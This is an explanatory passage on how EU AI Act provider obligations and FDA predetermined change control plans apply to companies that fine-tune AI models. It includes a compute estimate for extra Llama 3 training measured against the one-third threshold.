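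Modifying a model may also bring further legal duties. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into training the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission treats passing this threshold as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

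Very little fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. Training the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on another 100 billion tokens, as many as LegalOne's developers used, would take less than 1% of the computing used in its original training. Freshfields reports that if the original figure is unknown and impossible to estimate, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the additional Llama training would need about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which is below both thresholds.

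A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). But staying below it doesn't exempt a hospital or software company from other rules, such as those for medical devices or high-risk AI systems. The threshold measures computing, which is a poor guide to risk for patients because fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples takes almost no computing and can make a model less reliable.

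American medical-device policy focuses more on what a change does. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need a new review. Retraining a readmission model on newer patients would probably fit such a plan more easily than replacing the model it was fine-tuned from, because it is hard to specify in advance how the replacement will behave.
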